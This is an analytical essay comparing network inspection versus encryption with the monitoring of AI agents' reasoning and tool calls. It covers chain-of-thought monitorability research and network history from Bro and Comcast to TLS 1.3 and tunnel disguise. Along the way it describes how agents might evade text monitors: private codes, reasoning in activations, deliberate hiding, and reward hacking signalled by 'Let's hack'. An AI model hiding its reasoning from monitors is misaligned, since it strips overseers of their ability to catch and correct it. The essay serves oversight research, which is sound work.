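# What the contest between deep packet inspection and encryption implies for monitoring the text of AI agents

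## What packet inspectors and agent monitors read, and the argument that links them

Deep packet inspection (DPI) means reading the content of network packets, as well as their addresses, to classify, log, alter or block them. Internet providers, company security teams and state censors adopted it from the 1990s onwards, when anyone along the route could read most traffic. Encryption later made much of that content unreadable, so inspectors had to rely on what they could still observe.

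AI developers now oversee some of their most capable systems in a similar way. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools, writes a lot of text as it works, including its reasoning. A second program reads that text for signs of misbehaviour. If the text became unreadable, as encryption has made much network traffic, developers would lose one of their main safeguards. How likely that is depends on how similar the two kinds of inspection are, starting with what each one reads.

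### Packets, headers and signatures

A computer that sends a web page or a film over the internet cuts it into packets, typically of no more than about 1,500 bytes. Each packet starts with headers. The internet protocol (IP) header holds the addresses of the sending and receiving machines. The next header is often for TCP, the protocol that puts packets back in order. A TCP header holds sequence numbers, along with port numbers that identify the program at each end. The payload, which is the content the packet carries, follows the headers. Everything else about the packet is metadata, including the addresses, the packet's size, the time it passed and its place in the order.

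The machines where a connection starts and ends are its endpoints. Routers between them forward packets using only the IP header. The path often also includes a middlebox or two, which are devices that do more than forward packets. A DPI device is a middlebox that reads the payload. Some operators place it directly in the path, where it can block packets. Others send it a copy of the traffic from a tap on the line, which is enough for logging and alarms.

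The device compares payloads with a database of signatures, which are patterns that identify known kinds of content. A standard BitTorrent connection opens with a byte of value 19 followed by the words "BitTorrent protocol". A rule that looks for those twenty bytes at the start of a connection detects file sharing on any port. Because a pattern can be split across two packets, many devices reassemble the stream before they match it. The operator decides what happens after a match. Internet providers have slowed file sharing to reduce the load on their networks, and Chinese providers cut connections that contain a banned keyword.

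Suppose someone in an office looks up cardiology appointments on a clinic's website. The browser sends a request containing the word "cardiology", and the clinic's server returns a page. The office's middlebox can read more or less of this exchange depending on whether the site uses plain HTTP or HTTP over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web and most other internet traffic between endpoints.

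| Part of the exchange | Plain HTTP | HTTP under TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and ports of both machines | Readable | Readable |
| Name of the site | Readable | Usually readable, in the opening handshake |
| Page requested, with the word "cardiology" | Readable | Ciphertext |
| Cookies and browser details | Readable | Ciphertext |
| Page that comes back | Readable | Ciphertext |
| Size, timing and order of packets | Readable | Readable |

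A signature for "cardiology" matches only the unencrypted version. From the encrypted version, the office still learns that someone visited a clinic's website, when, and roughly how much data came back.

Encryption also limits what a monitor can read in an agent's own network traffic. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that looks for attacks in the traffic an agent generates. Packet captures showed the agent's connection behaviour and handshakes but typically not the content of encrypted requests. To read that content, the researchers also routed the traffic through a local proxy, a program on the agent's side that intercepts the connection and decrypts it.

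### What an agent writes while it works

A language model by itself only produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that runs a loop. The program gives the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. The program carries out the call, appends the result and gives the whole text back to the model. The loop repeats until the model writes a reply instead of another call. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, notes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that current systems browse the internet, write and run code, and collaborate with other agents.

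Agent text is all the text an agent produces in this loop. It consists of tool calls, messages to other agents, the final output and the chain of thought (CoT), which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers.

For example, a user might give an agent the harmless task of renaming forty holiday photos by date. In its chain of thought, the model writes that cameras store a date inside each file, that it should list those dates first, and that photos from the same day will need a number to tell them apart. Its first tool call lists the files, and the result shows thirty-seven dates and three blanks. The model then writes more reasoning, which includes the option of guessing the missing dates from neighbouring photos and a decision not to. It renames thirty-seven files with another tool call and writes in its reply to the user that three photos kept their old names because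 they had no date.

A text-level monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads agent text and flags signs of misbehaviour. Given the full transcript, it can read every step of this task. The instruction shows what the user wanted, and the tool calls and results show what the agent did and what it had learned by then. Only the chain of thought mentions the idea of guessing the dates. If the agent had guessed them without saying so, the tool calls would still show forty renamed files and only thirty-seven known dates, but not whether the agent had overlooked the missing dates or knowingly made them up. The transcript also leaves out the model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text, so the monitor can't see any reasoning that took place there and was never put into words.

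Some monitors see only part of an agent's transcript. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common for a language model to review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. Monitors can also use inputs other than text. OpenAI's internal system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), starts with probes on activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, further automated investigation, and finally human review.

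Monitoring an AI agent's written reasoning is a recent practice. A history by the Stanford AI Lab traces the first demonstration to 2023, when Naihin and colleagues monitored both the "thoughts" and the actions of an early agent called AutoGPT and found that access to the thoughts helped catch unsafe behaviour. Little followed until September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The term "CoT monitoring" (for "chain of thought") first appeared in research papers in March 2025, and developers were using the technique in production about a year later.

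In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green found that OpenAI and Anthropic send the raw chain of thought to customers' applications only as ciphertext, which the application returns unopened with its next request. The model developer can therefore read the reasoning behind an agent's actions, but the company that built its product on the agent cannot. A network operator between the two can't read any of the agent's text, because TLS encrypts the whole exchange.

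All this monitoring depends on monitorability, the degree to which a monitor can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing. UK AISI includes actions, outputs and any other evidence in its definition. Taylor and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. Under either definition, a model could write fluent, honest-looking reasoning and still score badly if that reasoning left out what the monitor needed to know.

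### Why there is reasoning to read

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why a machine would write down its plans in English that its overseers can read. The position paper, which has 41 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and elsewhere, gives two reasons, called necessity and propensity.

The necessity argument rests on the design of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information inside the model moves only up the stack. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. Hard problems take more sequential steps than fit in one pass through the stack, so the model has to use its chain of thought as working memory. The propensity argument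 covers easier tasks, where a model doesn't need written reasoning but tends to produce it anyway. The paper treats propensity as the weaker support, since training or a model's awareness of being watched could override it.

Neither reason guarantees that people can understand what the model writes, since a model could in principle give ordinary tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learned their habits from an enormous amount of human writing. The researchers call the two claims together the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. The need for working memory comes from the architecture, but readability depends on a learned habit and may not always hold.

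Training also makes a reasoning model's chain of thought unusually candid. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and developers have often scored only the final answer. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that would lower the reward if they appeared in an answer, such as an intention to cheat. Researchers have found models writing "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before doing roughly that.

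The paper also describes specific ways this could end. Heavier reinforcement learning could let the reasoning drift away from legible English. Developers could train the chain of thought directly, to make it shorter or more presentable, and weaken its connection with what the model does. Training on final answers could also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New architectures could let models reason at length in their activations without having to write anything. The paper also warns that more capable models might hide their reasoning on purpose, and that some harmful actions take so little thought that a chain of thought would never reveal them.

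They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them in decisions about training and release. Six months later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave similar advice. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) treats CoT monitoring as one of several layers of defence and advises developers, other things being equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice" and to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long problems.

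### The argument from encryption

Nobody appears to have published a full argument comparing agent monitoring with DPI. The closest is a later post by Green on Cryptography Engineering, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* He points out that a sandbox, a sealed environment for running an agent, must still let information in and out if the agent is to do useful work. Security then depends on monitoring that traffic, in volumes that only other models could read. He likens deciding which requests to permit to the long, losing fight against spam and computer viruses.

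That comparison is close, but it describes a different failure. A spam filter can usually read the message in front of it and loses by misjudging it. A DPI device faced with TLS has no message to judge. The argument from encryption therefore needs its own premises, and in reconstruction there are four:

1. Content inspection needs readable content at the point of inspection.
2. The inspected party can cheaply make its content unreadable.
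3. There is steady pressure to do so, often for reasons unrelated to evasion.
4. No other vantage point serves the inspector as well.

The conclusion is that text monitoring will stop working as a safeguard.

The record of network inspection is good evidence that inspectors need readable content, as the clinic example shows. The premise also applies to agents, but less strictly. A signature matches exact bytes, whereas a language model can interpret a paraphrase, a foreign language or clumsy shorthand. Agent text would therefore have to move much further from ordinary prose before a monitor could no longer interpret it.

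We can't learn from network history whether agents can easily make their text unreadable. Encryption is easy on a network because two endpoints with a shared key can scramble any payload and recover it exactly, so the program that uses the content never has to work with the scrambled version. A model has no separate step for encrypting and decrypting its reasoning. If it writes its reasoning in a private code, it must keep reasoning in that code, and if it writes nothing, it must do the work in its activations. According to the necessity argument, either should make it perform somewhat worse on hard problems.

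Recent research suggests that models are becoming harder to monitor through their chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what it contains. Stronger base models and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over it. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but they still expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. Taylor and colleagues, who test models before release, report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are already weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

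The history of network encryption suggests how pressures unrelated to monitoring could make an AI's reasoning unreadable to monitors. Websites adopted TLS largely to protect passwords and private data from thieves, and as a side effect middleboxes could no longer read the traffic. A developer who penalises long reasoning to save computing costs could just as inadvertently leave a monitor unable to read it. But the developer also chooses the training method and can decide not to put such pressure on the reasoning, as the Frontier Model Forum advises, whereas middlebox operators had no say in how browsers worked. Evidence that similar pressures exist in AI training would therefore not be enough to support premise 3. The pressures would also have to outweigh developers' own interest in readable text, a condition the argument leaves unstated.

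The claim that no other vantage point works as well needs evidence from both fields. Network inspectors could still read metadata after traffic was encrypted, and some moved to the endpoints. For agents, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three places to look besides the chain of thought: activations, external actions and communication between agents. Taylor's *Loss of Oversight* (2026) summarises the institute's report on them, which draws on interviews with 25 experts. The report rates the chain of thought as currently the most informative signal for monitoring. It finds that monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, useful when a harmful action is obviously harmful, and that methods for examining a model's internals are promising but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring and controlling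 actions would be enough to prevent harm.

Monitoring at the endpoint also has gaps. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on employees' computers, notes that software on the computer misses agents that run inside virtual machines or entirely in the cloud. A developer that runs its own model on its own servers is far better placed than such a company is, or than any internet provider was, because it has both the model's activations and the text before any encryption.

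## How encryption took readable content away from network inspectors

Network monitoring in the late 1990s relied on nearly all traffic being plain text. Paxson, in *Bro*, gave one of the first detailed accounts of a program that reads traffic to catch intruders. Bro had run at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory since April 1996, monitoring the single link between the laboratory and the rest of the internet. It required no changes to the laboratory's several thousand computers, which had many administrators.

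Bro kept whole packets only for six applications it could interpret, including file transfer and Telnet, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer. For other TCP connections it kept just the packets that open and close a connection, usually about four. These showed which machines communicated, when, for how long and how many bytes each sent. But Paxson found that reading the contents of login sessions was by far the most powerful way to detect break-ins. Bro searched what users typed for strings such as "eggdrop", the name of a chat tool that intruders often installed, and searched the replies for messages that popular attack programs print.

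Intruders could disguise plain text to some extent. Someone logging in as "root", the administrator's account, could type an extra letter and delete it, so that the login program received "root" but the bytes sent over the network also included the extra letter and the deletion. Bro countered this by testing several versions of each username. It could not counter encryption this way, so when it detected that a Telnet session had switched to an encrypted mode, it skipped the rest of the session.

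Roesch (1999) presented Snort, a much smaller program that let any administrator write searches like these. One example rule raised an alarm whenever a packet sent to a local web server contained "/cgi-bin/phf", the path of a script that attackers often looked for. To write a rule for a new attack, an administrator ran the attack on a test network, recorded the packets and picked out a distinctive string of bytes. Snort rules for one attack on Microsoft's web server were available within hours of its details appearing on a mailing list. Like any signature, those rules worked only on unencrypted traffic.

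### Comcast and BitTorrent

Around May 2007, customers of Comcast, then the second-largest internet provider in the United States, noticed that their BitTorrent transfers kept failing. One of them, Robb Topolski, recorded his traffic and found unexpected TCP reset packets, which tell a computer to close a connection.

Eckersley, von Lohmann and Schoen (2007), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then recorded a transfer at both ends. A computer on Comcast's network offered a public-domain book to a computer elsewhere. Each machine received a few resets that appeared to come from the other, but neither had logged sending any, so something between them was forging the packets. When the researchers repeated the test with other providers, only incoming connections to Comcast subscribers failed.

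Comcast said the practice was limited network management to avoid congestion, but the tests fit that explanation poorly. A 500-kilobyte file triggered resets on a line that had been idle for a day, and the pattern was the same after the user had uploaded about 500 megabytes.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) concluded in August 2008 that Comcast was using DPI to select connections by their contents. PBS's *FCC Rules Comcast Violated Internet Access Policy* (2008) reported that the commission voted 3–2 to order the company to stop but did not fine it. The D.C. Circuit vacated the order in *Comcast Corporation v. FCC* (2010) because the FCC lacked the legal authority to enforce such rules, according to the Benton Institute's *Comcast Throttles Peer-to-Peer Traffic*.

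File-sharers had begun to encrypt their traffic earlier. In early 2006, after several providers began slowing BitTorrent, the developers of popular BitTorrent programs introduced protocol encryption. Two programs that use it agree on a key and scramble the connection, including the opening words "BitTorrent protocol" that signatures matched. They also add random padding so the first messages have no fixed length. The encryption was weak even for its time, but its main purpose was to stop providers from recognising the traffic.

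This kind of encryption could make it harder for the provider to know which connections to reset, but it couldn't block a forged reset because it left the TCP header unprotected. Eckersley and colleagues expected providers to respond by studying traffic patterns, and thought the resulting arms race might eventually force providers to limit heavy users regardless of protocol. Comcast switched to such a system by the end of 2008, under pressure from customers and the FCC.

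### Surveillance and the standards engineers

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents showed that the agency and its allies were collecting internet traffic in bulk. Later documents described taps on the private links between data centres at Google and Yahoo. *Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* (Moriarty and Morton, 2018) recounts that companies like these responded by encrypting the links, and that large mail providers began to encrypt mail in transit.

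The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, discussed the disclosures at its meeting that November. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258; Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) recorded the IETF's decision to treat mass surveillance as a technical attack and to design protocols that would make it much more expensive or impossible. The document defined an "attack" as any behaviour that subverts what the communicating parties intend, without their agreement.

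Under that definition the inspector's motive doesn't matter. A spy agency, an advertiser and a criminal can all copy packets in the same way, so a protocol can't block malicious inspectors and still admit benevolent ones. Farrell and Tschofenig accepted that this would create difficulties, because network managers monitor packets and spam filtering requires reading mail. They wrote that "making networks unmanageable" was not an acceptable outcome, and they expected a balance to emerge over time.

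From then on, internet protocol designers deliberately worked to make traffic unreadable to anyone along the route. AI developers have not made a similar decision to make agent text unreadable.

### How most websites came to use encryption

Website owners had to turn on the protocols that the IETF published. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to the site's name. Most owners had to buy a certificate, prove by hand that they controlled the site, install the certificate and remember to renew it.

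Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began offering free, automated certificates to the public in December 2015. A program on the web server requests a certificate, proves control of the site by placing a file there or changing a DNS record, and renews the certificate before it expires. Moriarty and Morton list ACME, the protocol behind this process, among the developments that increased the use of encryption.

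Browser makers also pushed websites to adopt encryption. Google began to favour HTTPS sites slightly in its search results in 2014, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser labelled every plain HTTP page "Not secure". Browsers restricted some new features, such as the faster HTTP/2 protocol, to encrypted connections.

HTTPS carried about 40% of Firefox page loads in late 2015, half by early 2017 and about 80% by early 2020. In Chrome, according to Google, the share rose from 30–45% in 2015, depending on the operating system, to 95–99% by around 2020, and has changed little since. The two browsers have different users, but in both, plain text went from normal to unusual within about five years. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to devices on private networks, such as home routers, which can't easily get a public certificate.

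### How a TLS handshake keeps the key from a middlebox

The office middlebox from the clinic example sees every packet that passes between the browser and the clinic's server, including the ones they use to agree on a key. It still can't work out the key. In TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, the opening exchange, or handshake, goes as follows:

1. The browser sends a message called the ClientHello. It lists the encryption methods the browser supports, usually names the site it wants, and contains the browser's half of a key exchange.
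2. The server picks a method and replies with its own half of the exchange. Both sides can now compute the same secret, and they encrypt the rest of the handshake with keys derived from it.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs a record of the handshake with the matching private key. The signature proves that the browser is communicating with the clinic's server rather than an impostor.
4. The browser checks the certificate and the signature. Each side also sends a short code computed from the whole handshake, which would reveal any tampering.
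5. The browser sends its encrypted request for the cardiology page.

The key exchange in the first two steps is a version of a method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. It works with remainders. Suppose everyone knows the prime number 23 and the base 5. The browser chooses 6 as its secret number, and the server chooses 15 as its own.

- The browser computes 5⁶ = 15,625, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8.
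- The server computes 5¹⁵ in the same way and sends the remainder, 19.
- The browser raises the server's 19 to its own secret power, 6, and gets the remainder 2.
- The server raises the browser's 8 to its own secret power, 15, and also gets 2.

Both sides get the same result because each has raised 5 to the power 6 × 15, in a different order. The middlebox has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19. Multiplying 8 by 19 gives a remainder of 14, not 2, because it adds the secret exponents instead of multiplying them. To get 2, the middlebox needs one of the secrets, so it has to find the power of 5 that leaves a remainder of 8. With numbers this small, it can try 1, 2, 3 and so on, and succeed on the sixth attempt. Real connections use secrets with around 2²⁵⁶ possible values, usually on a mathematical structure called an elliptic curve, and nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to reverse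 the calculation.

A middlebox could go beyond listening and try to run a separate exchange with each side, but it couldn't produce the signature in step 3 without the clinic's private key. Companies that decrypt their employees' traffic get round this by installing their own certificate on every work computer.

### Forward secrecy and the dispute over TLS 1.3

Earlier versions of TLS also allowed a simpler way to agree on a key. The browser generated a secret, encrypted it with the public key in the server's certificate and sent it to the server. Anyone with a copy of the server's private key could decrypt that secret and use it to read the connection. The same private key worked for every connection the server had set up this way, including those recorded years before.

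Diffie-Hellman with new secret numbers for each connection removes this weakness. The private key only signs the handshake, and both sides delete their secret numbers afterwards. Someone who steals the private key can impersonate the server from then on, but can't read recordings of earlier connections. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy.

The old weakness was useful to some organisations. Moriarty and Morton describe companies that gave monitoring devices copies of their own servers' private keys so the devices could decrypt recorded traffic. A customer's payment might pass through a load balancer, a web server and several back-end systems, each with its own connection and sometimes its own addresses. When a payment failed, engineers traced it by decrypting packets at each stage, because the applications' logs were often too sparse to show what had happened. Some industries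 also had a legal duty to keep such records.

The designers of TLS 1.3 removed the old method. In September 2016 a group representing large US banks asked the IETF working group to keep it, arguing that its members needed it for security monitoring, fraud detection and troubleshooting. The request came late in the process, and the working group refused. In 2017 several engineers proposed a compromise in which a data centre's servers would reuse a Diffie-Hellman secret and share it with the monitoring system. One of these engineers was Matthew Green, the cryptographer who later examined how AI companies encrypt their models' reasoning. Opponents replied that nothing would confine the mechanism to data centres, and that a government could demand the same secret from a public website. Neither that proposal nor a later one that required the client's consent won enough support, and the IETF published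 TLS 1.3 without them in August 2018.

The supporters of passive decryption turned to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published its own variant a few months later. ETSI called it eTLS, then renamed it Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected to the name. In the small example, the server would use 15 for every connection over a long period and give the monitor a copy. When a browser sends 8, the monitor raises 8 to the power 15 and gets 2, just as the server does. An ordinary TLS 1.3 browser can connect to such a server without changes, but the connection lacks forward secrecy.

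The banks and data-centre operators owned the servers and had every right to read what arrived there. They lost an easy way to do so from the middle of their own networks. Their alternatives were to improve their logs, decrypt traffic at a gateway or weaken the protocol on their own machines.

### Names, lookups and transport headers

TLS 1.3 encrypted the server's certificate, which earlier versions sent unencrypted. An observer could still find the site's name in two other places. Before a browser connects, it asks a DNS server for the site's address, and for most of the internet's history it sent that request in plain text. The browser then repeats the name in the ClientHello, because one machine may host many sites and must choose the right certificate.

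The IETF standardised DNS over TLS in 2016 and DNS over HTTPS in 2018, and Firefox made encrypted DNS lookups the default for users in the United States in 2020. Encrypted lookups break a common filtering method that Moriarty and Morton describe. The provider watches for lookups of blacklisted names, sends the traffic for those sites through a proxy and checks each full web address there. If the provider can't read the lookups, it can't use them to choose which traffic to send to the proxy.

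The second place, the ClientHello, took longer to close. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the IETF made a proposed standard in March 2026. A company that hosts many sites publishes a public key, normally through DNS. The browser uses that key to encrypt its real ClientHello, which contains the name of the clinic, and puts the result inside an outer ClientHello with harmless values, such as the hosting company's name. The company's server decrypts the inner message and answers it or passes it to the right machine. If the server can't decrypt it, it completes the handshake using the outer message, which lets the browser fetch an up-to-date key and try again.

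An observer can still tell which hosting company the browser has contacted, but not which of that company's sites. Rescorla and colleagues note that the site can still be identified if the browser looks up its name in plain DNS or if the site has its own IP address. A clinic that runs its own server would therefore gain little, while a site that shares a large host with thousands of others could be hard to identify. Browsers that have no key for a site can send a dummy version of the encrypted field so that the real ones don't stand out.

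Chrome and Firefox had both added support for Encrypted Client Hello by late 2023, based on drafts of the standard. But a site benefits only if its host publishes a key, and Cloudflare was the first large host to do so. Many handshakes still reveal the site's name.

TLS encrypts the data that TCP carries but leaves the TCP header readable, and network engineers use the header's sequence numbers and acknowledgements to measure delays and lost packets. QUIC, a protocol that Google developed and the IETF standardised in 2021, replaces TCP and encrypts nearly all of the equivalent fields. An observer can still decrypt a connection's opening packets, because their key depends only on public values, and can read the site's name in them unless Encrypted Client Hello protects it. About a fifth of the requests that Cloudflare handled in 2024 used HTTP/3, the version of HTTP that runs over QUIC.

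### What operators said they lost

Moriarty and Morton collected the operators' side of this history in RFC 8404, published in 2018. Some of the losses concerned speed and cost. Providers had cached popular content close to their customers, but end-to-end encryption generally prevented those caches from detecting repeated requests. Mobile operators had used payloads to identify video and voice calls and give them priority on crowded radio links. When all traffic looked like HTTPS, they could no longer reliably distinguish a call from a large download.

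Other losses affected customers more directly. Parental filters that had blocked particular pages could now identify only the name of the site, so they couldn't separate suitable from unsuitable pages on the same blogging service. Mobile operators had shown customers who used up their data allowance a page explaining why the connection had stopped. They couldn't insert that page into an encrypted connection, so some customers found that nothing loaded. Company systems that searched outgoing traffic for medical records or card numbers also stopped working wherever they had depended on plain text.

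These are the operators' own accounts, and Moriarty and Morton say they don't endorse all of the practices. They also found that security monitoring suffered less than one might expect. Criminals had used strong encryption for years, and the machines controlling botnets (networks of hijacked computers) typically communicated over encrypted connections already, so security teams had learned to find malicious traffic without reading it. Spam filters still worked if they ran on the mail server, which decrypts incoming messages. Encryption most impaired the functions that ran in the middle of the network and had no access to either end.

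### Why people encrypted

The shift to encryption between 2015 and 2020 came mostly from ordinary sites, such as newspapers, shops and clinics, switching to HTTPS. People trying to evade inspection accounted for little of it. File-sharers encrypted BitTorrent so that providers wouldn't recognise it, malware authors encrypt their traffic to get past company security teams, and people in censored countries have similar reasons to disguise their connections.

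Web encryption began with commerce. Netscape introduced the predecessor of TLS in the mid-1990s so that customers could send card numbers to online shops. Later, some media companies encrypted their content to control who copied it, which Moriarty and Morton describe as a business motive separate from privacy.

Site owners also wanted their pages to arrive unaltered. Some mobile carriers inserted headers that identified their customers to advertisers, and some operators ran proxies that changed traffic to speed it up but occasionally made it worse. Moriarty and Morton report that practices like these pushed application providers towards encryption. The providers objected to middleboxes because of interference and poor performance, and had nothing of their own to hide from a security team.

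To protect privacy, the IETF explicitly set out to defeat one kind of inspector, and large companies encrypted their internal links for the same reason. But most site owners adopted HTTPS because they could get a free certificate, wanted to avoid a browser warning, or used a hosting company that turned it on for them, not because they wanted to hide anything from the inspectors who lost access. Nobody has measured how much adoption each motive explains, but the timing suggests that low cost and default settings mattered far more than any wish to avoid inspection.

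This supports the third premise of the argument from encryption, that pressure towards unreadable content often has nothing to do with evasion. The spread of encryption also helped those who did want to evade inspection. Malware that used HTTPS looked much like other traffic once nearly all connections were encrypted, whereas earlier an encrypted connection was unusual enough to justify a closer look.

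### What remained visible

Encryption hid some fields from inspectors earlier than others and left some readable. The table compares what an observer on the network path can read under three arrangements, the last of which assumes that the site's host supports Encrypted Client Hello.

| Information | TLS 1.2 over TCP | TLS 1.3 over TCP | TLS 1.3 over QUIC, with encrypted DNS and Encrypted Client Hello |
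|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Site name in the DNS lookup | Readable | Readable | Encrypted |
| Site name in the handshake | Readable | Readable | Encrypted, but the host's name is readable |
| Server's certificate | Readable | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Sequence numbers and acknowledgements | Readable | Readable | Encrypted |
| Pages requested and returned | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
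| Size and timing of packets | Readable | Readable | Readable |

Addresses stay visible because routers need them, and encryption barely changes the size and timing of traffic. An encrypted file is almost exactly as long as the original, and the packets of a video stream keep nearly the same timing. Both TLS 1.3 and QUIC let a sender add padding, but padding uses bandwidth. Even without it, carrying several streams on one connection blurs the pattern somewhat. Researchers have inferred a good deal from what is left, including which page someone visited.

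Operators hadn't needed the payload for many everyday tasks. Moriarty and Morton note that service providers' equipment is built to read only the outer headers, and that headers and packet sizes typically identify traffic quite accurately. A provider can often use the TCP header alone to find out why a customer's video stutters, though QUIC makes this harder.

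## Tunnels and disguised traffic

Even with HTTPS, the office middlebox from the clinic example can identify which site the browser contacted. A tunnel hides that too. It carries one protocol's traffic inside another's, usually to a relay server that forwards it. The most familiar kind is a virtual private network (VPN). The browser still runs TLS with the clinic, but its packets travel inside a second encrypted connection that ends at the VPN company's server, so the middlebox finds that server's address on the packets instead of the clinic's.

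The middlebox can also usually tell that the connection is a VPN, because most tunnelling protocols begin with recognisable headers or handshakes. An employer or censor that forbids VPNs can block the connection without reading anything inside it. To avoid this, some tunnels add obfuscation, which changes how the traffic looks to hide the protocol.

Hiding that two parties are communicating at all is even harder than hiding which protocol they use. An observer will always see packets, so the message has to travel inside something that looks innocent, such as a genuine video call. The call then serves as a covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant to carry it. Most of the contest between censors and tunnel developers has been about the easier goal of hiding the protocol.

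### Traffic that looks random and traffic that looks ordinary

Designers of disguised tunnels have mostly tried two ideas. The first is to make the traffic resemble no known protocol. A TLS connection opens with readable fields, but a fully encrypted protocol scrambles every byte from the first packet, so it contains no fixed text, such as the words "BitTorrent protocol", for a signature to match. A modified version of the remote-login program OpenSSH introduced this design in 2009, and popular tools such as Shadowsocks, VMess and obfs4 later adopted it.

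The other idea is to imitate a protocol that the censor allows. SkypeMorph made traffic from Tor, which relays connections to keep users anonymous, look like a Skype video call. StegoTorus imitated Skype or ordinary web browsing, and CensorSpoofer imitated internet phone calls. The imitated protocol had to be popular, because a censor could block an obscure one along with its imitations.

*The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) found that all three tools failed. An inspector who controlled only a Wi-Fi access point could often recognise them from a single session. The paper lists twelve requirements for a convincing imitation. An internet phone call, for instance, uses one protocol to set up the call, another to carry the sound and a third to report on its quality. An imitator has to reproduce all three and how they react to one another. It also has to respond to lost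 packets as the original would, and behave like a typical user in the right country.

Error responses are especially hard to imitate. Protocol standards often don't specify how to handle a malformed request, so two web servers can respond to the same one differently. Different versions of the same server program also have different bugs. An imitator therefore has to copy one particular version of a program, including bugs that nobody has discovered yet.

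SkypeMorph and StegoTorus reproduced the packet sizes and timing of a Skype video call but left out the TCP control connection that accompanied every real call. StegoTorus also hid data in PDF files that lacked the usual table listing where each part of the file begins. A middlebox could check for the missing table at full speed.

Adding a fake control connection wouldn't have been enough. When the researchers discarded a few packets from a genuine Skype call, traffic on its control connection increased sharply. A fake connection wouldn't react because it isn't linked to the call. The imitator has to prevent every such mismatch, since an inspector needs only one to detect the imitation.

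Houmansadr and colleagues concluded that imitation is fundamentally flawed and recommended running the genuine program and carrying the hidden traffic inside it. That removes many mismatches, but small differences in how a tunnel uses a real protocol can still reveal it. In 2011 Iran blocked all Tor traffic for several weeks after its censors noticed that Tor's Diffie-Hellman exchange used a different modulus from ordinary secure websites. (The modulus is the number 23 in the earlier worked example.)

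### How China blocked traffic that looked random

On 6 November 2021, people in China began reporting that their Shadowsocks and VMess servers had stopped working. Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) spent the next six months sending test messages between computers in China and the United States to find out why. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* reports that the firewall, China's system for filtering international traffic, let through connections that resembled known kinds of traffic and blocked the rest, without using a signature for either tool.

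The firewall's decision depended on the first data packet the user's computer sent. One test measured the average number of 1s among the eight bits of each byte. Encrypted data averages about four, because about half of its bits are 1s. Ordinary protocols usually average fewer, because their headers contain text and long runs of zeros. The opening message of a TLS connection from one version of Chrome averages 1.56.

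The firewall let a connection continue if its first packet met any of these conditions:

- It averaged 3.4 or fewer 1s per byte, or 4.6 or more.
- Its first six bytes were all printable characters, meaning the unaccented letters, digits, spaces and punctuation of the ASCII code.
- More than half of its bytes were printable.
- It contained more than 20 printable bytes in a row.
- Its opening bytes matched TLS or HTTP.

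The exemptions for text were necessary because some text has about the same proportion of 1s as random data. In the word "cardiology", an average of 4.4 bits per byte are 1s, which is within the suspicious range. But the exemptions covered only ASCII. When the researchers sent short strings of Chinese characters in two common encodings, the firewall blocked them all.

To estimate how much innocent traffic these rules would block, Wu and colleagues ran them on 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder, without blocking anything. They expected to find little or no censorship-evading traffic on an American campus. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of connections, or 9.7 million. Hundreds of thousands of these connections began with the same bytes, which would hardly ever happen with random data, so many of them were probably using ordinary protocols. Traffic crossing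 China's border may have a different mix, so 0.6% is only a rough guide.

China reduced the damage by applying the rules only to certain address ranges at popular data centres, where people often rent servers to run proxies, which relay their traffic. The firewall did not affect 98% of the 5.5 million addresses in the researchers' scan. Within the affected ranges, it blocked only about 26% of the connections that met its criteria, apparently at random. This still made a proxy hard to use, because a proxy user makes many connections, and after each detection the firewall blocked traffic from that user to the server for up to three minutes.

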